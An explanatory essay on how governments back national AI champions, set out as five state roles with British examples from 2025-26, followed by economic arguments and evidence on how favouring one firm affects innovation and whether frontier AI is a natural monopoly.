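# The state's role in a national AI champion: ownership, funding, oversight and room for competitors

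## What a national AI champion is and what a state can do for it

A national AI champion is a company, or a body with both public and private partners, that a government favours over others so that the country has its own developer of the most capable AI systems. Governments backed national champions in other industries long before AI. The British government supported the merger of four chemical companies into ICI in 1926, and European governments built up Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers. By 2018 China had designated five technology companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, as its AI champions. More recently, governments that used to leave AI to private investors have started to buy shares in AI companies, give them time on public supercomputers and sign them up as suppliers.

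Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given time. A model that reaches the frontier in January can be well behind it by December, so a government that wants to keep a firm there is taking on an ongoing cost.

A national champion is a firm that the government favours over other firms because it expects the firm to serve a national aim. An ordinary subsidised firm receives support that is also open to others, such as a tax credit that any company doing research can claim. A state-owned enterprise is a company whose shares the state holds. Many of these, such as municipal water companies, have no foreign rivals, and a champion can have private shareholders, as Tencent does. A public research laboratory runs on a public budget and exists to produce knowledge, so it doesn't need customers. A nationalised company is one the state took over from private owners,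 as the British government did in 1967 when it merged the country's 14 largest steel companies into the British Steel Corporation. None of these is automatically a champion, but any of them can become one, as British Steel did.

A champion also needs a vehicle, meaning the legal body, such as a company, agency or consortium, through which its backers own, fund and run it. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, reported that Cosine, a British developer of coding models, had signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others to build a British frontier model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. A project like that could be run by Cosine itself, by a new company that the partners own jointly, or by a public agency that pays Cosine as a contractor. The engineers and chips might be the same in each case, but different people would own the finished model and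 decide who may use it.

### Five roles for the state

Asking which of five roles a state has taken towards an AI firm is more useful than asking whether nationalisation has begun. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argued that the nationalisation of AI "has already begun", counting equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and the allocation of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems) as early forms of it. That seems too broad, because a government that lends a start-up chips has not taken it over and can stop lending next year. Britain offers examples of all five roles. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for ministers, called for national champions, and the government has since tried each role.

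- As owner, the state holds shares. In November 2026 the Sovereign AI Fund, Britain's state venture fund, and the public British Business Bank joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a designer of AI chips, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).
- As funder, the state hands over money and need not take shares. The unit behind the fund has put money into a dataset for AI-driven drug discovery, which a consortium called OpenBind is creating, as ministers reported in the one-year update, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026).
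- As customer, it buys what the firm makes. In August 2026 ministers opened the first contests under a £100 million scheme, described in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, to buy prototypes for the health service, defence, cyber security and more efficient computing.
- As supplier of inputs, it provides compute, data or permits. In April 2026 six start-ups won free time on the country's public AI supercomputers, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. The ceiling is a million chip-hours per start-up, or roughly 1,400 chips running for a month.
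- As overseer, it checks what the firm builds and sets limits on it. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested 30 frontier models by January 2026, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million.

A state can take on any one of these roles without the others. In that April round, only one company, Callosum, sold shares to the fund; the other six got computing time. According to *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (Kendall, 2026), the fund agreed a right of first refusal with five of those six, which lets it invest before outsiders when the company next raises money. The state can use this right to buy a stake later, though it may never do so. Winners of the procurement contests keep the intellectual property they create, so the state can end up with a working product and no stake in the company. The AI Security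 Institute tests models from American companies that the British state does not own.

A state that takes on one role tends to take on others. India's government has funded compute for domestic AI developers, and Kalash points to reports that it may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. Kalash also argues that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once unless firm barriers separate the people doing each job. A shareholder wants the share price to rise, but an overseer sometimes has to delay a product or order a recall, which lowers it.

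### What a share buys, and what a subsidy displaces

Ownership consists of cash-flow rights, which are a shareholder's claim on dividends and sale proceeds, and control rights, which are powers to vote, appoint directors, obtain information or veto decisions.

Suppose a state pays £10 million for a tenth of a start-up. If the company later pays £5 million in dividends, the state receives £500,000. If a buyer takes the whole company for £1 billion, the state receives £100 million (assuming no new shares have diluted its stake). The state's claims to these payments are its cash-flow rights. Its control rights are much weaker, because the holders of the other nine-tenths can usually outvote it and sell to a foreign buyer over its objection.

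Lawyers can also separate financial return from control completely. Non-voting shares would give the state the same £100 million but no vote on the sale. With a golden share, which carries vetoes over named decisions, the state could block the sale while owning almost none of the company and earning almost nothing from it.

In return for the state's help, Clifford wanted both a share of the economic gains and influence over how frontier AI is governed. The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* gives £10 million as the upper limit of an early-stage investment. In a company worth £5 billion, roughly Fractile's valuation in the November round, that buys a stake of 0.2 per cent. Such a stake could earn the state some money if the company does well, but it gives almost no influence unless the fund writes extra rights into the contract or the government has influence through another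 role, such as overseer.

Crowding out happens when public support for one firm causes others to invest, hire or enter less than they would have. Suppose a country has three AI laboratories, each spending £40 million a year on research, and the government gives the first one £60 million. If nobody reacted, total spending would rise from £120 million to £180 million. But the first laboratory uses the money to offer higher salaries, and the second loses half its researchers and cuts its spending to £20 million. The third laboratory's investors decide that they cannot win against a state-backed rival, and they close their laboratory. The first laboratory now spends £100 million and the second £20 million, so the total is still £120 million. The public has paid £60 million without increasing research spending, and the country has two independent attempts at the problem instead of three.

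That is the extreme case. If the other two laboratories had cut only £30 million between them, half of the public money would have been a real addition. Public money can also draw private money in, and Clifford's plan lists this as one of its principles. The Fractile round might be an example, since private investors such as CapitalG and Lightspeed put in money alongside the state, but they might have invested anyway. A list of investors can't settle this, because it doesn't show what they would have done without the government.

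### Why governments want champions now

The most practical motive for backing a champion is cost. Clifford noted in the UK government's plan that training the frontier models of 2024 took 10,000 times more computing power than training those of 2019, and expected similar growth by 2029. Clifford argued that incumbents were so far ahead that the market alone would not fund a new challenger, especially in the following two to three years.

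Dependence on foreign suppliers is another concern. Dina (2026) reported in *UK tech chief wants pension funds to back AI startups* that American companies still dominate the British government's AI contracts. A supplier's home government can also intervene, as the United States did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic temporarily withdraw its most advanced models. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the country could not risk relying entirely on overseas technology.

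Security overlaps with dependence but covers only the systems that armed forces and intelligence agencies run. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) gives security as a main reason for buying a stake in Agon, a start-up whose simulated battlefield lets developers train and test military AI without expensive field trials.

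Finally, governments want a share of the profits. If a few companies earn most of the money from AI, a state that holds shares in them can pass some of that money on to citizens. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a stake for this reason.

These motives do not all lead to the same policy, and some do not lead to a champion. A state that only wants profits can buy shares in whichever companies look best, including foreign ones. A state that worries about dependence cares much more about who can give the company orders. Clifford's plan counts Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, among Britain's local winners. But Google owns it, so an American company receives the profits and makes the final decisions. The laboratory brings Britain valuable jobs and skills but gives the British government no claim on the models.

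### The British aim, and where it stands in late 2026

Clifford's plan, which ministers presented to Parliament in January 2025, proposed "true national champions at critical layers of the AI stack". The stack includes chips, data centres, models and applications, so a maker of specialised chips could meet that aim without training a frontier model. Elsewhere in the plan, Clifford set a more demanding aim, asking for British companies at the frontier itself, and cited the agencies that steered industry in Japan and Singapore in the 1960s as examples to follow.

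The plan was one adviser's report, but the government soon committed to acting on all 50 recommendations, according to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. Its 2025 spending review set aside up to £500 million for a new unit to "support the emergence of national AI champions", in wording reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons. In June 2026 the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) extended that ambition to chips.

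In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and broke up the department that had run this policy. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute into the Cabinet Office and added an AI Taskforce close to the prime minister. The new government kept the policy itself. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the new chancellor, John Healey, told Parliament in October that "nowhere is the necessary role for the state clearer than in AI". Healey also gave the fund more money, but the amount is unclear. HM Treasury put the increase at £60 million, and a month later the Cabinet Office put it at £140 million. Added to the original £500 million, that makes a fund of between £560 million and £640 million.

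Neither figure is large for this purpose. In September 2026 British technology executives asked the government for more than £20 billion for AI infrastructure, over thirty times the higher figure for the fund (Koopman, 2026, *'Resilience or reliance'*). Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had already lowered expectations in January, saying that on data centres "we shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" (quoted in The Stack, *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*). So at the end of 2026 the British government officially wants champions and has made fairly small investments in start-ups. One of these start-ups may grow into a champion in its own layer, and Fractile looks like the best candidate so far. But the strongest general-purpose models still come from American companies, and the fund has not yet done anything on the scale needed to change that.

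### The favour and its cost to rivals

On its website, the fund tells founders that "The United Kingdom is your unfair advantage", which is a fair description of the policy. Companies that the fund invests in get visa decisions within a working day and help in finding public contracts and data, and the fund can add free computing time. There is a serious argument for concentrating help. Clifford warned that spreading a large amount of compute thinly would achieve little, and this is probably right, since one laboratory with all the chips it needs may be able to beat anything produced by ten laboratories with a tenth of those chips each.

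But the champion's rivals need the same things. Favours that let one firm reach the frontier can also weaken its potential challengers, and a government may want those challengers later if the champion turns out to be slow, expensive or the wrong choice.

Some favours to a champion harm its rivals much more than others. A quick visa for a foreign engineer takes almost nothing from other firms, and one of them may later hire that engineer. Time on a fully booked public supercomputer leaves less for other firms. If a government gave one company exclusive use of a national health dataset, no rival could train on those records until the deal ended, however much money it raised.

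## How a favoured firm can weaken innovation, and when it does not

State favours can hold back a champion's rivals. They can also weaken the champion's own reasons to innovate, even if every rival has all the chips and data it wants.

### Profits that a new product would replace

Suppose a champion earns 100 from its current model and could build a new one that would earn 140. Its customers would switch from the old model to the new one, so the champion would gain only 40. A newcomer that built the same model would gain the full 140, because it has no existing sales to lose. If development costs 60, only the newcomer would profit from building it.

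A firm that earns a lot from the status quo has an interest in preserving it. Economists call this the replacement effect. Kenneth Arrow set out the argument in 1962, and Shapiro (2012) points out in *Competition and Innovation* that it fits common sense.

The example assumes that nobody else can build the new model. Suppose instead that if the champion waits, a rival will build it with probability p, and the old model will then earn nothing. By waiting, the champion can expect to keep 100 × (1 − p), so its gain from building the new model is 140 − 100 × (1 − p), or 40 + 100p. The gain is 40 if the rival has no chance of succeeding, 90 if it has an even chance, and 140, the same as for a newcomer, if it is certain to succeed. If development costs 60, the champion invests once p is above 0.2.

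Protection meant to help a champion innovate can therefore discourage it from doing so. A government that keeps rivals away, for example with an exclusive contract, lowers p. The champion then has more money to spend on a new model but less reason to build one.

A champion that fears entry may even have a stronger motive to innovate than the newcomer. Suppose that if a rival launched the new model first, the champion's old model would keep some customers, and the two firms would cut prices until the rival earned 60 and the champion 30. The champion would have earned 140 by launching first, so it would lose 110, while the rival would gain only 60. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made a similar argument in 1982. They concluded that an established firm would patent new inventions before anyone else could, and so would tend to keep its control of the industry.

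Gilbert and Newbery's result assumes that a firm which pays for research gets the invention. Reinganum, in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, made the outcome uncertain. A rival may then spend heavily and fail, while a champion that held back keeps its old profits and saves its money, so the replacement effect returns. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, also objected that if firms can sell their patents, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the patent race. The champion might still end up with the new technology, but it would have to buy it from the newcomer.

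A 2013 draft of Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* measures how these forces compared among hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. The established firms had strong reasons to get in ahead of newcomers and could innovate more cheaply, but they still innovated later. Igami attributed at least 51 per cent of the gap in timing to cannibalization, in which a new product takes sales from a firm's old one. These firms faced many newcomers, so a champion with a protected market would probably wait longer.

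A favoured firm's reluctance to replace its own profitable product may be weaker in AI. A frontier model loses much of its value within months whether or not its developer replaces it, so a firm that keeps selling an old model earns less and less from it. The exception is a champion with long government contracts, which can keep earning from a model that nobody else would choose.

### A budget that the state will top up

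The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state firms in socialist economies rarely closed, however much money they lost. He said these firms had a soft budget constraint, meaning that they expected the state to rescue them. Managers who expect a rescue have less reason to cut costs or give up on a failing project.

Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 that a funder can keep paying for a poor project even if it makes a sensible decision every time, so weak politicians aren't necessarily to blame. Suppose a champion asks for 100 to train a model, and its managers privately know that the plan is poor. The government pays, and the model turns out not to be good enough. Another 100 would turn it into something worth 130, while stopping now would leave nothing. The first 100 can't be recovered, so the government pays again and ends up 30 better off than if it had stopped.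 Over the whole project, it has spent 200 to get 130.

The managers could predict that the government would make the second payment. If they had expected it to refuse, they might never have proposed the project, because they would have faced a public failure. Threatening to refuse would do little to deter them, because everyone knows that refusing would cost the government 30.

Dewatripont and Maskin found that splitting the funding among several lenders can help, since a lender who comes in late gains less from a rescue and is more willing to refuse one. A government backing a champion is in nearly the opposite position, because it is a single funder with a great deal of money and would be embarrassed if a firm it had called a national champion collapsed.

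Frontier AI makes this worse because competing models keep improving. A model that is six months late has to compete with better models than its developers planned for, so it may need a larger training run to reach the competitive position that the original budget was meant to achieve. Each request for more money can be reasonable on its own.

Even *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), which calls for middle-sized countries to build a joint public AI company, argues, without giving figures, that early European Union subsidies for chipmaking produced firms that depended on public money and struggled to grow without it. But research often runs late for good reasons, so a government that never renewed funding would close some projects just before they worked.

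### Chips, power, people and customers

Foreclosure means shutting rivals out of an input or a group of customers that they need to compete. A private firm usually does this on purpose, but a government can do it by accident when it gives its champion priority access to several such inputs or customers.

The damage depends largely on how quickly supply can grow. Chips trade on a world market, and a mid-sized country's champion buys too few of them to stop others from ordering. Electricity is much more local. If the grid around a city has 500 megawatts to spare and the champion reserves 400, every other developer there has to share the remaining 100 until the grid company builds new lines, which can take years. The reservation limits them even if the champion doesn't use the power.

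People fall somewhere in between, because a country can recruit from abroad, but few engineers anywhere have trained a frontier model. Some of the engineers the champion hires from its rivals will leave after a few years to start companies, taking useful experience with them. If the champion's contracts forbid staff from joining or founding a competitor, the country loses that benefit too.

Customers may matter even more. Tan and colleagues report that in July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world's consumer chatbot market, while Le Chat, from the French developer Mistral, had less than 4 per cent in France itself. Where consumers already prefer a foreign product, the government may be the largest customer a domestic developer can hope to win. A ten-year exclusive contract with the health service would give a champion steady income and feedback from thousands of users. Other domestic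 developers would get neither, and would find it hard to show a hospital abroad that their product works.

All of this affects investors first. An investor could, for example, put 50 into a start-up that has a 30 per cent chance of winning business worth 200. The average return is 60, so the investment is worth making. The government then announces a champion and says it will buy from that firm. The start-up has the same engineers and the same odds in the rest of the market, but the business it could win is now worth only 150. The average return falls to 45, which is less than the 50 invested, so the investor keeps the money. The start-up loses the investment even though the government has taken nothing from it and may not yet have spent anything on the champion.

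Nobody can count the companies that investors decided not to fund, so this harm is easy to ignore or exaggerate. Tan and colleagues argue that private firms in middle-sized countries already have too little reason to develop large frontier models. If they are right, a champion that sticks to such models deters almost no one, because few firms would have tried to build them anyway. It could do more harm by moving into fields such as legal or medical software, where a country may have dozens of start-ups with willing investors.

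### Evidence from British patents

Arrow's argument suggests that competition helps innovation. A tradition going back to Joseph Schumpeter holds instead that firms innovate in the hope of a period of high profits, so very strong competition can reduce the reward for innovating. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) looked for both effects in data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange.

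They sorted the firms into 17 industries and counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as one minus the industry's average profit margin, after deducting the cost of capital. A value of 1 means that prices just cover costs, and 0.9 means that firms make an average margin of 10 per cent.

Patents rose with competition and then fell, in an upside-down U. In the paper's preferred version, the logarithm of expected patents follows the curve 387.46c − 204.55c², plus fixed amounts for each industry and year, where c is competition, measured as one minus the margin. The curve peaks at about 0.95, a margin of roughly 5 per cent, which was close to the median in the data. An industry would get about 36 per cent fewer weighted patents with a margin of 10 per cent than at the peak, and about 44 per cent fewer with no margin.

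These figures could mislead if causation runs the other way, since a firm with a brilliant invention may come to dominate its market. To deal with this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition that had little to do with patents, such as the Thatcher privatisations, the European single market and the remedies that Britain's competition authority imposed on particular industries. The curve hardly moved. (When they used research spending instead of patents the shape was similar, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.)

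The explanation depends on how far apart the firms are. Suppose a clear leader in an industry would earn 100. If two equally advanced firms avoid competing, each earns 50, and pulling ahead adds 50. If they compete until neither makes a profit, pulling ahead adds 100, so both try harder to innovate. A firm that has fallen behind earns nothing now. Catching up would bring it 50 if the leader then avoided competing with it, but nothing at first if a price war followed. Competition therefore encourages innovation when firms are level, but discourages firms that are behind from trying to catch up.

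Most national AI champions would start behind the American companies, so this model gives some support to sheltering these champions. A developer trying to catch up needs to believe it will earn something once it does.

Shapiro thinks people draw the wrong lesson from such models. In much of this research, "more competition" means that rivals copy an invention more quickly, which naturally lowers the reward for inventing. Stronger protection for inventions would address that, and a firm can have such protection while still having to compete for every customer. Shapiro prefers to ask whether sales are contestable, meaning that a firm can take profitable business from others by offering customers something better. This seems the more useful test for a champion. It is also compatible with Schumpeter's view, because the firm that wins those customers can grow very large.

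Shapiro applies the same reasoning to mergers. In 2004 American regulators decided not to challenge the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two firms developing a certain kind of treatment for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. Shapiro argues that regulators should presume such a merger slows research unless the firms can show large enough benefits, such as combining skills that neither has alone. Governments have often created champions by merging domestic firms, and the same objection would apply to merging a country's only two frontier laboratories.

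### Evidence from Chinese subsidies

The British study is about competition in general. In *Industrial Policy and Competition*, Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015) studied whether it matters if the state supports a few firms or many, a question closer to champion policy.

In one theory, two strong firms would rather not compete with each other. Without a tax break, they make different products, and neither has much reason to improve. A tax break open to both firms in the more promising market can bring them both into it, where each has to innovate to get ahead. A tax break for only one firm doesn't have this effect, because the other still stays away.

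To test this, they used Chinese data on medium and large manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. After excluding foreign-invested and majority state-owned firms, they had more than a million observations. They scored how widely each kind of support was shared among firms in the same city and industry, from 0 when one firm received everything to nearly 1 when many firms received equal amounts. When comparing this score with a firm's productivity, they left out the firm's own support so that the result would not simply reflect officials picking strong firms.

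Productivity was higher where more firms shared the support. Moving from the most concentrated support to the most widely shared was associated with a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent for subsidies, 9 to 10 per cent for tax holidays and 6 to 8 per cent for cheap loans. No government would make so large a change. A more realistic increase of one standard deviation was associated with a gain of just over 1 per cent for subsidies. That gain rose to about 3 per cent when Aghion and colleagues gave extra weight to support for young firms, but there was no similar increase when they gave extra weight to support for large firms.

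These effects are modest. The paper also concludes that subsidies do more good in sectors that were already competitive, but its main regressions show no significant extra benefit in those sectors. Where subsidies were spread more widely, business shifted slightly more slowly towards the more productive firms, unless the money favoured younger or larger firms. A city government that was becoming more competent might also have spread its subsidies more widely and improved its roads in the same years, which would make the subsidies look more effective than they were.

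The larger question is how far a study of Chinese manufacturing applies to frontier AI. Five machinery makers that split a subsidy can each still buy a better lathe, but if five laboratories split the money for one frontier training run, none of them may be able to train a frontier model. Aghion and colleagues note that China's home market was big enough for several efficient producers in most industries. For smaller economies they suggest competition from abroad, and point to South Korea, which made the firms it supported compete on world markets. Their evidence therefore supports exposing a champion to competition, but gives much weaker support for requiring that its competitors be domestic.

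### Deutsche Telekom, Airbus and TSMC

Responding to OpenAI's proposal to give the US government a 5 per cent stake, the American free-market think tank R Street argued that government ownership of transformative technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". It considers even a small stake dangerous because officials start to influence business decisions and managers learn to please officials. It expects frontier AI to suffer more than most industries because success there depends on speed, risk-taking and competition for talent. Its main historical examples are Deutsche Telekom, Airbus and the carmaker Renault, whose board the French state overruled in 2015.

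Germany first sold shares in Deutsche Telekom to the public in 1996, and the state is still its largest shareholder. R Street blames this stake for Germany's slow broadband. It argues that a state-backed company had little reason to replace its copper network and good reason to lobby for rules that protected it.

Germany does lag, especially in fibre, but state ownership cannot explain the gap with Scandinavia that R Street cites. The Norwegian state owns more than half of Telenor, and the Swedish state is the largest shareholder in Telia. Britain was also late to fibre, even though BT was fully private by the mid-1990s. BT also spent years getting more speed out of old copper lines.

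The replacement effect explains more of what happened. Telekom was earning good money from copper, and fibre would have replaced much of that income. Until the early 2000s, it also owned most of Germany's cable television network, its most obvious rival, which could have brought fast internet into millions of homes.

Regulation mattered too. In 2007 Germany adopted a law that largely exempted new telecoms markets from regulation, which would have let Telekom keep rivals off its new high-speed network. The European Court of Justice ruled against the law in 2009. The state's shares in Telekom may have made the law more attractive, because a government that owns part of a company gains when its rivals do badly. If so, R Street is partly right, but the harm came through the rules, and a government without shares could have passed the same law to please a large employer.

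Airbus fits R Street's argument less well, and R Street itself calls the record mixed. In the late 1960s Europe's aircraft makers were too small and scattered to compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, pooled their efforts with public funding. Tan and colleagues count Airbus among the most successful examples of coordinated industrial policy. Airbus started with no profitable airliner to protect, and most airlines were free to buy American aircraft. Its A320 entered service in 1988 with digital fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the wings and tail. Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner followed seven years later.

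In 1997 Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, which left Airbus as Boeing's only serious competitor in large jets. Without Airbus, airlines might have faced a monopoly. But Airbus had also taken sales from McDonnell Douglas and may have hastened its end, so airlines probably gained less from Airbus than a comparison of two suppliers with one would suggest.

The Airbus A380, a double-deck airliner, shows the drawbacks of government ownership. In 2006 production problems put it more than two years behind schedule, and R Street puts the parent company's initial loss at $7 billion. When Airbus needed to cut jobs, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over whose workers would lose theirs. Airbus's chief executive called the political interference "a poison".

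State ownership clearly caused the fight over jobs, but its part in the delay is less certain. The wiring didn't fit because engineers in Germany and France had used different versions of the same design software. That kind of mismatch can happen when work on an aircraft is divided between countries for political reasons. But Boeing, which had no government shareholders, spread the work on its 787 around the world for commercial reasons and delivered it more than three years late. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the A380 failed, and they advise against permanent national quotas for contributions to a joint AI company.

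TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is a state-backed firm that has not stagnated, but R Street's examples do not include it. Taiwan's government put up nearly half of its starting capital in 1987, and the Dutch company Philips was the largest other investor. The state later sold most of its shares but still owns about 6 per cent of the company. At first, TSMC was well behind the leading American and Japanese chipmakers. It made only chips that other companies had designed, so it had no older products of its own to protect. Many of its customers were abroad and could go elsewhere. It also had a domestic rival, UMC, which had come out of the same government research institute seven years earlier.

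One success or a few failures cannot show how state ownership usually turns out. To justify saying that it "reliably" fails, R Street would have to compare all the technology firms in which governments have held shares with similar private ones. Its broadest evidence is research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which it cites as showing chronic underperformance among state-owned firms. In the Chinese data, firms with more public ownership also tended to have lower productivity. But governments often take over firms that are already in trouble, or keep them open to save jobs, so poor performance can be the reason for state ownership as well as its result.

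### When the harm is largest

TSMC and the early Airbus differed from Deutsche Telekom mostly in their starting positions. They were newcomers that had to take customers from other firms, while Telekom already had customers and owned the wires that its rivals needed. These are only three companies, but the pattern fits both Arrow's argument and the evidence from disk drives.

The harm should therefore be largest when a government favours a firm that is already profitable at home and guarantees it years of public contracts. It grows if power or data is scarce, and if other domestic developers could have raised private money. A public promise never to let the firm fail would also create a soft budget constraint, because the firm could expect the state to cover its losses.

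The harm should be smallest when the champion is new, earns most of its income abroad, and has to compete even for government work. It also helps if the state builds new computing capacity for the champion instead of taking it from others. Britain's small stakes in start-ups come close to meeting these conditions. Fractile, for example, has to persuade AI companies to buy its chips when they could buy Nvidia's.

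Support that does little damage to innovation in a champion's early years can do a lot later, if the firm succeeds. A newcomer that wins has profits to protect, more jobs for ministers to worry about and more influence over the rules. The damage can therefore grow when the champion looks strongest and ministers have least reason to question the support.

Some signs of weaker innovation would show up early. The champion might hold back a better model until a competitor releases one, or a missed target might lead to a larger grant. More of its income might come from customers who had no other choice, and investors in its domestic rivals might start asking what the government plans to do next. A late release is the most ambiguous of these signs, because a developer can also hold a model back for good safety reasons. A government can't tell which reason applies from the release date alone, so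 it would need to know when the model was finished and what happened to it before release.

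## Deciding whether to back one champion, several firms or none

Backing a champion can do lasting damage to other firms, so a government should first check that it needs one. It can ask four questions in order. What does the country need AI for? Can it meet that need by buying access to foreign models or by running open ones? If not, does meeting that need require a frontier model? And does a frontier model cost so much that the government can pay for only one developer?

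### Buying access and running open models

A tax office sorting letters needs a cheap and reliable model, and last year's is good enough. An intelligence agency needs a model that no foreign government can monitor or switch off. A team defending the electricity grid against hackers may need the best model available, because the attackers may have it.

Most buyers use closed models, which a developer keeps on its own servers and lets customers query for a fee. These buyers get the best models on sale without paying to develop them, but they can lose access overnight. The American government had domestic reasons for the Anthropic withdrawal in June 2026. The policy researcher Anton Leicht (2026) pointed out in *The Moonshot* that Washington had not seriously considered the effects on its allies. Even a country with excellent relations with the United States could have lost access.

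Open-weight models avoid that problem. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the model. No foreign government can withdraw a copy already on a server in Manchester. But these models trail the best closed ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the lag at about three months for some capabilities but more than six months in general. It adds that some licences rule out important uses (Meta bars most military uses of its Llama models), and that security agencies may press companies to stop publishing weights once open models become dangerous enough.

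These drawbacks are tolerable for most public services. A hospital can write its appointment letters without a national champion by using an American model and keeping an open one ready in case the American one becomes unavailable. It needs computers that can run the open model and staff who have practised switching to it.

Abecassis and colleagues consider both options, as well as national champions, inadequate. They rate each option on capability, sovereignty and cost, and only their own proposal, a partnership of several countries, does well on all three. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the other options already exist and have visible faults, while the partnership is still a plan.

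### Whether a fast follower would be enough

Some needs require a developer under national control but not the best model in the world. A fast follower, meaning a developer that aims to stay a fixed, short time behind the frontier, might meet them much more cheaply.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives two reasons why following the leading AI developer is cheap. First, better methods roughly halve the cost of training a model of a given quality every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $350 million a year later. Second, models improve slowly as developers add computing power. In influential measurements from 2020, a language model's prediction error was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power used to train it. A model trained with a tenth of the computing power therefore had only about 12 per cent more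 error.

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a better model, and reported that training it cost just over $5 million. That figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that other developers can now copy what DeepSeek learned. Leicht considers such figures "wildly misleading" as a guide to budgets. A developer also has to pay for experiments, for further training after the main run, and for the AI agents that now write much of its code.

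Leicht's main objection to fast followers, which doesn't depend on their cost, is that they don't help whether or not the United States withholds its best models. If it does, a follower can no longer see the models it is supposed to copy, and a second-best model is little use against rivals who have the best ones. If it doesn't, a country can import better models and spend the money it saves on using them well.

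This leaves out the cases in between, such as June's temporary withdrawal. Suppose losing foreign models for a month would cost a country 100, but only 20 if its banks and hospitals could switch to a domestic model that was six months behind. If there is a one in ten chance of such a month each year, the domestic model is worth 8 a year as insurance. But an open model already on domestic servers would provide much of the same insurance for little more than the cost of running it. A subsidised domestic model therefore has to provide enough additional benefit to justify its cost. It would do so if foreign companies stopped publishing weights, or if the country wanted to train a model on secret data without showing anyone how.

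The other disagreement is about whether followers could keep up if the leading models were kept secret. Many followers use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, and Leicht is right that secrecy would end that. Goldstein and Salib's two reasons don't require access to the leader's answers. But costs fall partly because of published research and engineers who change employers, and both could stop if governments treat the best models as military secrets. The leaders would also have better AI agents working on their next models. Nobody has had to follow leading models that were hidden for years, so there is little evidence either way.

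Leicht thinks governments should encourage fast followers if ordinary economic policy is enough. That seems right, and it suggests giving modest help to several firms. A government would need a stronger reason to put most of its money into one.

### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

One such reason would be that the market has room for only one developer. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. In symbols, C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of production, Q is the market's total output, and Q₁ and Q₂ are any two amounts that add up to Q. Water supply is an example, since a second set of pipes under the same street would nearly double the cost without bringing anyone more water.

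AI looks like a natural monopoly at first, because a model is expensive to train and cheap to query. In 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, Vipra and Korinek expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly (*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*).

*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), written for RAND, an American research organisation, sets out a way to test whether that market is a natural monopoly. It examines how alike the competing models are, whether the cost per user falls as a developer grows, and how much of its spending a developer could never recover. It also considers whether a model becomes more valuable as more people use it, and whether one firm can spread its costs over several products. It classes chips, training data and research as fixed costs, and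 the computing needed to answer users as a variable cost, which it treats as less significant.

That last judgement soon went out of date. Goldstein and Salib's rough figures for OpenAI are about $1 billion to train GPT-5 and about $5 billion to answer ChatGPT's users. On those figures, one developer could serve everyone for $6 billion, while two developers who each trained a model and shared the users would spend $7 billion. One is still cheaper, so this is a natural monopoly by the strict definition, despite the title of their paper. But the second developer adds only a sixth to the total cost, and customers could easily gain more than that from lower prices and better models, given that OpenAI alone expected to earn more than $13 billion in 2025. Goldstein and Salib's figures therefore show only a weak tendency towards monopoly.

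They also doubt that a large user base gives a lasting advantage. Many economists expected popular models to collect more data from their users, which would improve the models and attract more users. Since late 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, so well-designed problems now matter more than records of users' conversations.

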